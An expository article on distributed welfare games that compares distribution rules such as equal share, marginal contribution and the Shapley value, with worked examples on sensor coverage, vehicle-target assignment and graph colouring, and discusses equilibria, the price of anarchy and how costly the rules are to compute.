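# Distributed welfare games: choosing how to share welfare among self-interested agents so that their equilibria are good

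## What a distribution rule does

A distributed welfare game models a group of independent agents who each choose which resources to use. The agents may be sensors that each watch one part of a field, vehicles that each head for a target, or people who each take on a task. Each resource produces welfare that depends on which agents chose it, and the system's designer wants the total welfare over all resources to be large. The designer leaves the choices to the agents but fixes in advance a distribution rule, a formula that credits each agent at a resource with some amount, given who else is there. An agent's utility is the sum of its credits, and each agent chooses whatever gives it the most utility.

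Engineers use such models when central control is impractical. In *Generalized Efficiency Bounds In Distributed Resource Allocation*, Marden and Roughgarden give the example of placing sensors. There may be too many sensors for one computer to place well, the terrain may be uncertain, and a need for stealth may limit communication. Sensors that place themselves avoid these problems, and the system keeps running when some of them fail. But nobody checks the overall arrangement, so its quality depends heavily on the distribution rule.

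Two common distribution rules are equal share, which splits a resource's welfare evenly among its users, and marginal contribution, which gives each user the welfare that would be lost if that user left. Both sound fair, but they can lead the same agents to quite different equilibria.

### Two small games

Suppose each resource is a site to watch, and a site yields its full value once at least one agent chooses it, so a second agent adds nothing. This is a covering problem.

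In the two-site game, two agents each choose between site A, worth 1, and site B, worth 0.4. The best arrangement has one agent at each site, for a total welfare of 1.4.

| Where the agents are | Total welfare | Credits under equal share | Credits under marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at A | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 |
| One at A, one at B | 1.4 | 1 and 0.4 | 1 and 0.4 |
| Both at B | 0.4 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0 and 0 |

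Under equal share, an agent alone at B collects 0.4 but could collect 0.5 by joining the other agent at A, so it moves and leaves B unwatched. Once both agents are at A, neither gains by leaving. This is a pure Nash equilibrium (equilibrium for short), meaning a joint choice from which no agent gains by changing only its own choice. It is the game's only equilibrium under equal share, and its welfare is 1 out of a possible 1.4. Under marginal contribution, an agent at A beside another agent earns nothing, because A would keep its full value if that agent left. Either agent gains 0.4 by moving to B, so the agents spread out.

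The three-site game leads to the opposite conclusion. Agent 1 chooses between sites A and B, each worth 1, and agent 2 chooses between B and C, where C is worth 0. Total welfare is highest, at 2, when agent 1 chooses A and agent 2 chooses B.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Total welfare | Credits under equal share | Credits under marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
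| A | C | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| B | B | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 |
| B | C | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

In the last row, agent 1 is at B and agent 2 is at C. Under marginal contribution, agent 1 earns 1 and would also earn 1 at A, while agent 2 earns nothing and would earn nothing at B, which already has a user. Neither gains by moving, so this arrangement is an equilibrium, with half the possible welfare. The best arrangement is also an equilibrium. Under equal share, agent 2 would earn 0.5 by joining agent 1 at B. That would reduce agent 1's earnings to 0.5, so agent 1 would do better by moving to A. The best arrangement is the only equilibrium under equal share.

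The bad equilibrium remains even without the ties in the table. If B is worth 1.01 and C is worth 0.01, both agents strictly lose by moving, and the welfare is still only about half of the best. The agents stay put because agent 2 gets no credit for crowding a site that already has a user, even where the crowding would push the other agent somewhere useful. In the two-site game, the same crowding leaves a site unwatched. The three-site game is the simplest case of an example that Marden and Roughgarden use to show that equal share can have the better guarantee.

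### Potential, diminishing returns and the price of anarchy

An equilibrium may not exist. One way to prove that one exists is to show that the game is a potential game, which means that a single function of the joint choice, called the potential, changes by exactly as much as an agent's credit whenever that agent alone changes its choice. A joint choice with the highest potential is an equilibrium, because any profitable move would raise the potential further. Agents who take turns making profitable moves must also eventually stop, since each move raises the potential and there are only finitely many joint choices.

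Both small games are potential games under both rules, but with different potentials. Marden and Wierman note in *Distributed Welfare Games with Applications to Sensor Coverage* that the potential for marginal contribution is total welfare itself. The arrangement with the greatest welfare is therefore always an equilibrium under this rule. In the two-site game, the potential is 1 with both agents at A and 1.4 when they spread out, and the difference of 0.4 is what the agent who moves to B gains. For equal share in a covering problem, the potential adds a site's full value for its first user, half for the second, a third for the third, and so on. That gives 1.5 with both agents at A and 1.4 when they spread out, so the potential is highest at the worse arrangement.

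Guarantees about equilibria usually need some restriction on how welfare grows with the number of users. The most common is that the welfare function is submodular, or has diminishing returns, meaning that an extra agent adds no more to a larger group than to a smaller one. Covering is the extreme case, in which the first agent adds all the welfare and later ones add none. Returns diminish more gradually in the vehicle-target problem, where a target's welfare is its worth multiplied by the probability that at least one of the assigned vehicles destroys it. If each vehicle succeeds half the time and the target is worth 1, the first vehicle adds 0.5, the second 0.25 and the third 0.125. If vehicles never miss, the problem becomes covering.

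The price of anarchy of a game is the welfare of its worst equilibrium divided by the best possible welfare. It is about 0.71 for equal share in the two-site game and 0.5 for marginal contribution in the three-site game. The price of anarchy of a rule is the lowest such ratio over a class of games. Designers care about the class because they often have to fix the rule before they know which sites there will be, what the sites will be worth, or which agents can reach them.

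One game can therefore give only an upper bound on the price of anarchy. If the value of B in the two-site game rises from 0.4 to 0.5, staying together at A is still an equilibrium under equal share, but it yields a welfare of 1 when 1.5 is possible. So equal share cannot guarantee more than two thirds of the best welfare in covering problems, and games with more agents might lower this bound. A lower bound requires a proof that covers every game in the class. Marden and Wierman show that the price of anarchy can be arbitrarily close to 0 when welfare functions are unrestricted, but that some rules guarantee at least half the best welfare when the functions are submodular.

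The price of stability is the same worst-case ratio, but computed with each game's best equilibrium instead of its worst. For marginal contribution it is 1, because the best arrangement is always an equilibrium. In the three-site game, the rule has one optimal equilibrium and one that loses half the welfare. The price of stability is a fair guide to the rule's performance only if something steers the agents to the optimal equilibrium.

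Papers define the price of anarchy in two ways. Singh and Brown (2026), in *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games*, divide the equilibrium's welfare by the best possible welfare, so values run from 0 to 1 and higher is better. Marden and Roughgarden divide the best possible welfare by the equilibrium's, so a guarantee of half the best welfare becomes a price of anarchy of 2. Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, also use this second ratio, where 1 is best and higher is worse. An upper bound on one ratio corresponds to a lower bound on the other, so readers should check which one a paper uses.

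### Writing preferences instead of eliciting them

A designer has two jobs. The first, utility design, is to choose the distribution rule, which determines what the equilibria are. The second, learning design, is to give the agents a procedure for revising their choices until they reach an equilibrium. Learning design matters even when the distribution rule is well chosen. In the three-site game, agents who use marginal contribution and take turns making profitable moves will stay where they are if agent 1 starts at B and agent 2 at C. If both start at B, agent 1 moves to A on its first turn, which produces the best arrangement.

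Designing a distribution rule is closely related to mechanism design in economics, which also sets up games in which self-interested behaviour leads to a good outcome, but usually deals with people who know things the designer does not. In the classic example, one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a slice, so the cutter does best by cutting evenly, and nobody has to say what a slice is worth to them. *Mechanism Design Theory in Control Engineering* (2022) traces the method to the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who worked out how to use incentives to get agents to reveal private information.

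Marden and Roughgarden contrast programmable agents with bidders in an auction. A seller holds an auction to find out who would pay the most, but the designer of programmable agents writes their preferences and so has nothing similar to find out. "Self-interested" then means only that a program picks the option with the largest credit. The designer's difficulty is that mechanism design usually assumes a centre that can hand out the goods and pick the most favourable of several equilibria, and a swarm of sensors has no such centre. The lecture slides *Game Theoretic Learning for Distributed Autonomous Systems* similarly distinguish settings such as traffic and voting, where the players and their preferences are given, from settings such as mobile sensor coverage, where an engineer chooses both.

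Distribution rules are harder to apply when the agents are people. Marden and Wierman mention transport systems, where a planner has no authority to assign people to roads. A distribution rule can still serve as a payment scheme there, but only if people respond as the model assumes. The result is also harder to measure. Shilov and colleagues give a two-player example in which welfare is the sum of the players' payoffs. Tripling one player's payoffs does not change how anyone behaves, but it moves the price of anarchy from 3/2 to 13/8 (on the scale where 1 is perfect). How much either figure means depends on whether one person's payoff can be compared with another's. This problem does not arise in an engineered system, because the designer states the welfare function directly.

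### Where the framework came from

Marginal contribution entered this line of work as the "wonderful life utility", which credits each agent with the difference between the group's result and the result with that agent's actions removed. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999) proposed it in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, as part of research at NASA's Ames Research Center on how to set the goals of many learning programs so that they would not work against each other. They named it after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him.

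Their test was a version of the El Farol bar problem, devised by the economist Brian Arthur. Each week, 168 simulated agents each picked one of seven nights to go to a bar. A night's reward rose with attendance up to six people and fell after that, so there were far too many agents to fill every night at its best level. Each agent kept a running estimate of the reward from each night and mostly chose nights that had rewarded it well. The researchers compared giving every agent the whole group's reward, splitting each night's reward equally among those who attended, and using the wonderful life utility.

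With all nights alike, a typical run at week 2,000 had an average group reward of 13.05 under the wonderful life utility, 6.01 under the group reward and 3.25 under the equal split. Under the equal split, agents moved to whichever night was least crowded until all seven were equally overcrowded. Under the wonderful life utility, a seventh agent on a night with six lowered that night's total and so received negative credit. The agents ended up with six people on each of six nights and the other 132 on the remaining night, which was already ruined by crowding. Giving every agent the group's reward eventually reached the best outcome, but took more than 30 times as long as the wonderful life utility, because each agent's own effect was hard to distinguish from the effects of 167 others.

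Marginal contribution suits the bar problem because surplus customers reduce welfare there and the rule lowers their utility accordingly. In a covering problem, a surplus agent does not reduce welfare, and the rule can leave one idle, as in the three-site game.

In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001), Wolpert and Tumer compared group rewards to stock options, which tie an employee's pay to the company's results. Stock options work better in a small company than in a large one, where hardly anyone can see their own effect on the share price. Wolpert and Tumer also found that the wonderful life utility usually worked better when they replaced the agent's action with its average action instead of removing the agent. Later authors normally use "marginal contribution" to mean the version that removes the agent.

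Arslan, Marden and Shamma (2007) applied these ideas to assigning vehicles to targets. They treated each vehicle as a self-interested decision maker and split the design into two steps. The designer first chooses utilities that concern only the vehicle's own situation yet align with the overall objective, then gives the vehicles a negotiation mechanism. In their simulations, the vehicles consistently reached near-optimal assignments as long as the utilities were well designed.

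Marden and Wierman then studied the choice of utilities apart from any one application. Their 2008 conference paper defined the distributed welfare game, in which each agent receives a fraction of the welfare at each resource it uses, and the fractions at a resource add up to at most one. For every rule, they mainly asked whether an equilibrium exists and how the equilibria compare with the best arrangement. They suggested that "price of localization" would be a better name than "price of anarchy" here, since the loss comes from letting agents act on local credits. Their 2013 journal article, *Distributed Welfare Games*, gave the framework its full treatment. Equal share and marginal contribution remain standard points of comparison. Singh and Brown define both in their 2026 paper, in a form that counts only the users of a resource whom the agent can observe.

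## Setting up the problem and its requirements

To model a practical problem as a distributed welfare game, the designer must specify the agents, the resources, each agent's possible choices and the welfare each resource produces. The designer chooses the distribution rule afterwards, but these earlier decisions largely determine which rules will work.

### The model

Number the agents from 1 to n. Each agent has an action set, and each action in it is a set of one or more resources. A joint choice a contains one action for every agent. Write Sᵣ for the group of agents who chose resource r. Total welfare is a sum over resources:

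W(a) = Σᵣ Wᵣ(Sᵣ)

The welfare function Wᵣ gives a number for every group of agents that might gather at r, and 0 for the empty group. The distribution rule fᵣ turns that number into credits, so that fᵣ(i, S) is what agent i receives at r when the group there is S. An agent's utility is the sum of its credits:

Uᵢ(a) = Σ fᵣ(i, Sᵣ), over the resources r that agent i chose

The welfare at one resource therefore cannot depend on what happens at another. *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria* (Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman, 2014) drops Marden and Wierman's conditions that credits be non-negative and add up to at most the welfare. It also allows negative welfare, so the same model covers costs. In routing, for instance, a road's welfare is minus the total delay of its drivers.

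### Three translations

In sensor coverage, suppose an event will happen in one of several sectors, and that vᵣ is the chance that it happens in sector r. Sensor i notices an event in a sector it watches with probability pᵢ, independently of the other sensors. A group misses the event only if every member misses it, so

Wᵣ(S) = vᵣ × (1 − the product of (1 − pᵢ) over all agents i in S)

Total welfare is then the probability that some sensor detects the event. The resources are the sectors, not the places where the sensors stand. If a sensor can see three sectors from a hilltop, those three sectors form one of its actions. Detection probabilities may vary between sensors and between sectors, but not with a sensor's position, because Wᵣ depends only on which sensors are watching sector r. The model is therefore only an approximation for a sensor that sees a sector well from the hilltop and badly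 from the valley.

Vehicle-target assignment uses the same formula, with vᵣ as the worth of a target and pᵢ as the probability that vehicle i destroys a target it attacks. Limits on a single vehicle go into its action set, which excludes targets out of range and includes pairs of targets if the vehicle has two weapons. Limits on combinations of vehicles' actions cannot be handled this way, because the agents choose independently and any combination can occur. If two particular vehicles must not attack the same target, the designer has to add a penalty to the target's welfare function.

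Graph colouring needs many such penalties. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some of which are joined by edges. A proper colouring gives joined vertices different colours, and the aim is to use as few colours as possible. *Strategic Coloring of a Graph*, by Escoffier, Gourvès and Monnot, describes a practical case in which network users send data along fixed paths. Users whose paths overlap need different wavelengths or time slots, and needing fewer of them makes the network more efficient.

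Panagopoulou and Spirakis, in *A Game Theoretic Approach for Efficient Graph Coloring*, turned this into a game without using a distribution rule. Each of the n vertices is an agent that picks one of n colours. Its payoff is 0 if a neighbour has the same colour, and otherwise the number of vertices with that colour, including itself.

A distributed welfare game for the same problem takes the colours as resources. Let each colour in use cost 1, and let each edge whose two ends share a colour cost another 2:

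Wᵣ(S) = −1 − 2 × (the number of edges within S), for any non-empty S

The highest total welfare is minus the smallest number of colours in a proper colouring. Fixing a clash always raises total welfare, because moving one of the two vertices to an unused colour subtracts at most 1 for the extra colour and adds at least 2 for removing the clash.

The Shapley value credits each agent with its marginal contribution averaged over all orders of arrival. The first vertex to arrive at a colour brings the cost of 1, and each of its k users is equally likely to be first, so each bears 1/k. For two neighbours who share a colour, the later arrival brings the cost of 2, so each of them bears 1 on average. A vertex's credit is therefore −1/k, minus the number of neighbours who share its colour. Here is how one vertex would rate four colours:

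| Other vertices with that colour | Panagopoulou and Spirakis's payoff | Shapley credit |
|---|---|---|
| Three, none of them a neighbour | 4 | −0.25 |
| One, not a neighbour | 2 | −0.5 |
| None | 1 | −1 |
| Three, one of them a neighbour | 0 | −1.25 |

Both utilities rank a vertex's colours in the same order, except that the hand-built payoff treats all clashes as equally bad while the Shapley credit gets worse with each clashing neighbour. This difference never affects a vertex's best choice. The other vertices use at most n − 1 colours, so a free colour always exists, and both utilities rank it above any clash. The two games therefore have the same equilibria.

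Panagopoulou and Spirakis had to prove that an equilibrium exists. Among the colourings with the fewest colours, they chose one that makes the largest colour group as large as possible, then the second largest, and so on, and showed that no vertex would gain by changing colour. They also had to find a potential, which is half the sum of the squared group sizes. With the Shapley value they would have had both without further work, because it produces a potential game for any welfare functions.

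Their existence proof also shows that some equilibrium uses the fewest possible colours, which the Shapley value does not guarantee in general. Their potential limits how many moves the agents can make before reaching an equilibrium. If the agents start from a proper colouring, each profitable move raises the potential by at least 1, so on a graph with ten vertices, at most five of which are mutually unjoined, they reach an equilibrium within 20 moves.

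### Problems that do not separate

Some objectives are not sums over resources. Marden and Wierman mention assigning people to tasks to maximise profit or minimise completion time. Profit is a sum over tasks, but if completion time means when the last task finishes, it is a maximum, and no choice of Wᵣ for the separate tasks will reproduce it. The same is true of the objective for a group of robots that must all stay in radio contact, since the value of one robot's position depends on the whole formation.

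Sometimes choosing different resources solves the problem. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues describe a broadcaster who must be connected to a set of users through a network. One model assigns each group of users the cost of the cheapest tree of links that reaches all of them, and this cost does not divide naturally between resources. If each user instead chooses its own path, the links become the resources, and the total cost is the sum of the link costs, each of which depends only on who uses that link. However, the users may then settle on links that do not form the cheapest tree.

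When agents only decide whether to take part, the designer can make the problem fit the model by treating the whole system as one resource. But each agent's credit then depends on every other agent, so the design loses most of the advantage of being distributed.

### What the designer knows in advance

The designer usually knows the welfare functions but not the action sets. For example, an engineer can work out how several vehicles' chances of success combine before knowing which targets will appear or which vehicles will be in range. *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden, 2018) assumes that the designer does not know the number of agents, the number of resources or the action sets, because this information may be unreliable, or unavailable because of communication limits or privacy. The designer knows only which welfare functions might occur,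 and commits to one rule for each. Singh and Brown also do not fix the resources or action sets in advance, but their designer knows which agents can observe which others.

The rule is thus defined for a type of resource, not for a particular game. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues explicitly require resources with the same welfare function to use the same distribution rule. If a new sector needs watching, the sensors apply the rule for sectors of that type. If a sensor fails, credits change only at the sectors it was watching.

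The approach scales because the design work grows with the number of types of welfare function, not with the number of agents or joint choices. Ten sensors with five options each have nearly ten million joint choices, and the designer never has to look at them.

The drawback is that the designer cannot fit the rule to the game. Different rules work better in the two-site and three-site games above, although both are covering problems. The designer therefore needs a rule with an acceptable guarantee for every game that can be built from the same welfare functions.

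### Locality, information and tractability

A simple way to align agents with the designer is to make each agent's utility the total welfare, or an equal share of it. The arrangement with the highest welfare is then an equilibrium. But each agent has to know what every other agent has chosen to calculate its own utility, which Marden and Roughgarden consider too demanding for vehicles in the field. They want utilities to be local, meaning that an agent's utility depends only on what happens at the resources it uses.

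The equilibria are the same whether each agent's utility is the total welfare or its marginal contribution to that welfare. Total welfare is a potential function for the marginal contribution utilities, so the same moves are profitable under both. Using marginal contribution therefore makes the utilities local without making the equilibria worse.

Even under a local rule, an agent needs some information about resources it is not using. A sensor deciding whether to move to another sector must know which sensors already watch that sector. Paccagnan and colleagues therefore let each agent use information about all the resources it could select. Settings where agents lack this information require a different analysis.

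Rules also differ in how much an agent must know about the welfare at a single resource. For example, if two sensors with detection probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 watch a sector worth 1, together they detect an event with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

| Rule | Welfare values needed | Credit of the 0.8 sensor | Credit of the 0.5 sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share | The present group | 0.45 | 0.45 |
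| Marginal contribution | The present group, and the group without the agent | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Shapley value | Every subgroup | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Equal share requires only the welfare of the whole group, which the agents might be able to measure. Marginal contribution also requires the welfare the group would produce without the agent whose share is being calculated. The Shapley value requires the welfare of every possible subgroup, and a group of 20 sensors has more than a million subgroups.

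The extra information lets marginal contribution and the Shapley value guarantee at least one equilibrium. Equal share ignores how much each agent contributes, and Marden and Wierman give a two-player game with unequal players in which it leaves no equilibrium. When welfare functions are anonymous, the Shapley value is the same as equal share, so knowing the number of agents sharing the welfare is enough to guarantee an equilibrium.

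Information and tractability are separate requirements. A sensor that knows the detection formula and its companions' probabilities has enough information to compute the Shapley value but may not have time. A sensor that can only measure the welfare at its sector lacks the information to compute its marginal contribution, however fast its processor is. The designer therefore needs to know whether agents will calculate welfare or observe it.

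### Existence and efficiency

Since the action sets are unknown, a rule has to meet Marden and Wierman's two main requirements, existence and efficiency of equilibria, in every game in the class. Existence matters partly because a price of anarchy describes only equilibria. If a game has none, the agents may keep changing their choices forever, and a good price of anarchy does not bound the welfare along the way. Marden and Wierman also ask whether a rule produces a potential game.

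### Whether the credits must add up

A rule is budget balanced if the credits at each resource add up to the welfare there. Marginal contribution often isn't. Suppose three users share a network link that costs 1 to build. The link would cost the same if any one of them left, so marginal contribution charges each of them nothing and the cost isn't covered. Equal share charges each user a third, which covers it. If instead a task worth 1 needs two people, each person's marginal contribution is 1, so the credits add up to 2.

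When the credits are money and people have to share a real cost or revenue, the designer cannot ignore a difference between the total credits and the total welfare. The same can happen with programmed agents if different companies own them and the credits become payments between the companies. An outside party who covers deficits or keeps surpluses would relax the requirement that the totals be equal.

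Sometimes the constraint is only an upper limit. *Compensation Design* (Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2026) studies a platform that pays creators from a fixed budget and may leave some of it unspent. Each creator has a private cost and decides whether to take part. One rule pays each creator the budget multiplied by the creator's marginal contribution and divided by the total value of all contributions. If value has diminishing returns, these payments never exceed the budget, and an equilibrium exists whenever every creator's cost is below the budget.

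If Shapley values replace marginal contributions in that formula, the platform spends its whole budget, but there may be no equilibrium, even when each cost is a small part of the budget. The Shapley value guarantees an equilibrium in distributed welfare games, but that guarantee does not apply here because the platform divides its budget in proportions that come from a different quantity, the value of the contributions.

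Budget balance is optional when the agents are machines that share no real money. Paccagnan and colleagues accept the requirement for cost sharing but write that it has "little bearing" on the design of utilities for multiagent systems. The credits are only numbers that a program compares, so multiplying all of them by ten would not change any agent's choice. For the same reason, Marden and Wierman's weaker condition, that credits add up to no more than the welfare, restricts such a designer little. If a rule gives out credits that total up to twice the welfare, the designer can meet the condition by halving every credit.

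Exact budget balance is a much tighter restriction, because it fixes the sum of the credits for every possible group. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues show that if a budget-balanced rule always guarantees an equilibrium, it must share out the actual welfare. Without budget balance, the designer can share out a substitute welfare function instead, and so has many more rules to choose from. Budget balance can also prevent the best arrangement from being an equilibrium.

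One reason to keep budget balance when the agents are machines was that it made the analysis easier. Smoothness, a standard technique for bounding the price of anarchy, gives no guarantee if the credits can add up to more than the total welfare. Paccagnan and colleagues show that its bounds are too pessimistic when the credits add up to less. They instead use a linear program that computes the exact price of anarchy for anonymous welfare functions, whether or not the rule is budget-balanced.

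## Computing the standard rules

Five distribution rules recur in work on distributed welfare games: equal share, proportional share, marginal contribution, the Shapley value and the weighted Shapley value. Each is computed for one resource at a time, so the formulas below omit the subscript r from W and f.

In the example used throughout, vehicle 1 destroys a target worth 1 with probability 0.8 and vehicle 2 with probability 0.5. Together they produce a welfare of 0.9, the same as the two sensors described earlier.

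### Equal and proportional share

Equal share has the simplest formula:

f(i, S) = W(S) / |S|

Each vehicle receives 0.9 / 2 = 0.45.

Proportional share gives agent i a fixed positive weight ωᵢ and divides the welfare in proportion to the weights:

f(i, S) = W(S) × ωᵢ / (the sum of ωⱼ over all agents j in S)

The designer chooses the weights. If the weights equal the success probabilities, vehicle 1 receives 0.9 × 0.8/1.3 ≈ 0.554 and vehicle 2 receives 0.9 × 0.5/1.3 ≈ 0.346.

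Both rules are budget balanced and need only the welfare of the group present, but they link credit poorly to contribution. A third vehicle with no ammunition would add nothing at this target, yet it would receive 0.3 under equal share. Neither rule guarantees an equilibrium for every welfare function.

### Marginal contribution

The formula for marginal contribution compares the group with and without the agent:

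f(i, S) = W(S) − W(S without i)

Vehicle 1 receives 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and vehicle 2 receives 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. These credits add up to 0.5, although the welfare is 0.9. The missing 0.4 is the probability that both vehicles hit, 0.8 × 0.5. When both hit, each would have destroyed the target even if the other had missed, so neither earns credit.

At a target worth 1, an agent's credit is simply its own success probability multiplied by the probability that all the others miss.

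### The Shapley value

The Shapley value averages an agent's marginal contribution over all orders of arrival, and two vehicles can arrive in two orders.

| Order of arrival | Vehicle 1 adds | Vehicle 2 adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 2, then 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

In each order, the agents' additions sum to the full welfare, so their averages over all orders do too. The Shapley value is therefore budget balanced.

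With more agents, many orders put the same agents ahead of agent i, and the formula groups them together:

f(i, S) = Σ [ |T|! × (|S| − |T| − 1)! / |S|! ] × [ W(T with i) − W(T) ]

The sum runs over every subgroup T of the other agents, including the empty one. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the agents in T arrive before i, and the second is the welfare i then adds.

For a target, the Shapley value splits the credit for a hit equally among the vehicles that would hit it. Vehicle 1 hits alone with probability 0.4, and both vehicles hit with probability 0.4, so vehicle 1 receives 0.4 + 0.4/2 = 0.6. Vehicle 2 hits alone with probability 0.1, so it receives 0.1 + 0.4/2 = 0.3.

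An agent's credit can therefore fall because a companion improves. *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified O(n²) Computation of Shapley Vectors* (Wei and Wei, 2025) gives an example with three devices on a network, where the quantity to divide is the probability that an attacker compromises at least one of them. The formula is the same as for a target. If the devices' probabilities of being compromised are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, their Shapley values are about 0.384, 0.231 and 0.106. If the second device's probability rises to 1/2, the third device's value drops to about 0.097, because its contribution is more often redundant.

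The same averaging explains why the Shapley value reduces to equal share when the welfare function is anonymous. Suppose three vehicles each succeed half the time. The first to arrive adds 0.5, the second adds 0.25 and the third adds 0.125. Each vehicle is equally likely to arrive first, second or third, so each expects (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125) / 3 ≈ 0.292, which is a third of the total of 0.875. The same holds for any anonymous function, because what an agent adds then depends only on its place in the order.

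### Subgroup terms and the weighted Shapley value

The weighted Shapley value is easiest to compute after splitting the welfare into subgroup terms. The term for a subgroup T is the part of the welfare that appears only when every member of T is present:

d(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) × W(R), over all subgroups R of T

At the target, vehicle 1 alone has a term of 0.8 and vehicle 2 alone has 0.5. The term for the pair is 0.9 − 0.8 − 0.5 = −0.4, which corrects for counting double hits twice. A group's welfare is the sum of the terms for all its subgroups, here 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.9.

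As Gopalakrishnan and colleagues show, marginal contribution and the Shapley value differ only in how they treat these terms. Marginal contribution gives every member of T the whole term, while the Shapley value splits the term equally among them. The weighted Shapley value splits it in proportion to the weights:

f(i, S) = Σ d(T) × ωᵢ / (the sum of ωⱼ over all agents j in T), over all subgroups T of S that contain i

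If vehicle 1 has weight 2 and vehicle 2 has weight 1, vehicle 1 gets two thirds of the pair's term and vehicle 2 gets one third.

| Rule | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 | 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 |
| Shapley value | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 |
| Weighted Shapley value, weights 2 and 1 | 0.8 − 0.267 ≈ 0.533 | 0.5 − 0.133 ≈ 0.367 |

The larger weight lowers vehicle 1's credit from 0.6 to 0.533 because the vehicle now bears more of a negative term. Under proportional share, the same weights give vehicle 1 a credit of 0.6, up from 0.45 with equal weights. A designer who wants to reward an agent should therefore check the signs of the terms before raising its weight.

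Haeringer (1998), in *A New Weight Scheme for the Shapley Value*, reports that the game theorist Guillermo Owen interpreted an agent's weight as its slowness to arrive. With weights of 2 and 1, vehicle 1 arrives last with probability 2/3, so its credit is 1/3 × 0.8 + 2/3 × 0.4 ≈ 0.533, as before. An extreme version, which Gopalakrishnan and colleagues call the generalised weighted Shapley value, also lets the designer sort agents into classes that always arrive in a fixed order. If vehicle 1 always arrives last, it receives 0.4 and vehicle 2 receives 0.5.

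Haeringer proposed using the inverse of each weight whenever a term is negative, so that a larger weight always helps the player who has it. At the target, vehicle 1 would bear one third of the −0.4 and receive about 0.667, leaving 0.233 for vehicle 2. But in one of Haeringer's three-player games, the modified rule gives one player a credit of −1.05 even though no player's arrival ever reduces the total. With three or more vehicles of unequal weight at a target, the modified rule is also no longer a weighted Shapley value for any choice of weights, so by Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' results it cannot guarantee an equilibrium.

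The designer often doesn't need weights. *Network Cost-Sharing without Anonymity* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2015) models users sharing network links and puts the differences between users into the cost function. Suppose two users place demands of 1 and 3 on a link whose cost is the square root of the total demand, which is 2 in this case. The smaller user adds 1 to the cost if it arrives first and 2 − √3 ≈ 0.27 if it arrives second, so its ordinary Shapley share is the average, about 0.63. The larger user's share is about 1.37. Similarly, when vehicles share a target, the welfare function includes their success probabilities, so the ordinary Shapley value already gives the better vehicle a larger share.

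### Why the Shapley value can be expensive

For an agent in a group of k, the Shapley formula has one term for each subgroup of the other agents, or 2^(k−1) terms. That is 512 terms for a group of ten and about 537 million for a group of thirty. The weighted version needs the same welfare values. Researchers have good reason to think that no shortcut exists for some welfare functions. In weighted voting, for example, where a group succeeds if its votes reach a quota, computing the exact Shapley value is as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula.

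How hard this calculation is depends partly on what the designer starts with. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues point out that if someone has already listed the welfare of every group, the calculation is short compared with the list. It becomes hard when the agents have only a compact way to look up each value, such as the formula for a target, and need exponentially many values.

Because welfare is separate at each resource, k is the number of agents at one resource, not in the whole system. In a system of a thousand sensors with at most six in any sector, each credit has at most 32 terms. A sensor comparing five sectors computes five credits, which is still little work. The exact formula becomes hard to compute when many agents can choose the same resource.

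Gopalakrishnan and colleagues also describe a way to do the heavy computation in advance. For any welfare function W, there is a second function whose marginal contributions are the Shapley values of W. The designer gets it by dividing each subgroup term by the size of the subgroup. At the target, the terms become 0.8, 0.5 and −0.2, so the second function is worth 0.8 for vehicle 1 alone, 0.5 for vehicle 2 alone and 1.1 for both. The marginal contributions are 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6 and 1.1 − 0.8 = 0.3, which are the Shapley values. The designer computes exponentially many values once, and each agent then looks up two. This is practical for 20 agents, whose table has about a million entries, but a table for 50 would have more than 10¹⁵.

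### Welfare functions that make it cheap

The Shapley value is easy to compute for anonymous welfare functions, where it is the same as equal share. It is also easy to compute when a resource's welfare depends only on its best user, as in a sector where only the sharpest sensor's picture is useful. Economists call the cost version the airport game, in which aircraft share a runway that must be long enough for the largest. All users split the part that the smallest user needs, all but the smallest split the next part, and so on. If the picture qualities are 0.8 and 0.5, the two sensors split the first 0.5 and the better one takes the remaining 0.3, for credits of 0.55 and 0.25. Most of the computation is sorting the users.

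Welfare may also be a sum of pieces that each involve only a few agents. In *Computing Shapley Values, Manipulating Value Division Schemes, and Checking Core Membership*, Conitzer and Sandholm represent such problems as a set of independent issues. An agent can compute its Shapley value for each issue and add the results, so the running time grows exponentially only with the number of agents involved in a single issue. *Marginal Contribution Nets* generalises this to lists of rules, each of which adds value when a particular group is present, and gives an algorithm that runs in time linear in the length of the list. In the graph colouring game described earlier, each clash is such a rule.

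A target does not split up in this way, because every subgroup of vehicles has a nonzero term. Its product formula provides a different shortcut. Imagine that each vehicle arrives at a random moment between 0 and 1, which makes all orders equally likely. If vehicle i arrives at time t, another vehicle j has already arrived and hit with probability pⱼt. Vehicle i makes a difference only if it hits and none of the earlier arrivals did, so for a target worth 1

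f(i, S) = pᵢ × ∫₀¹ (the product of (1 − pⱼt) over all other agents j in S) dt

For vehicle 1 this is 0.8 × ∫₀¹ (1 − 0.5t) dt = 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, and for vehicle 2 it is 0.5 × ∫₀¹ (1 − 0.8t) dt = 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

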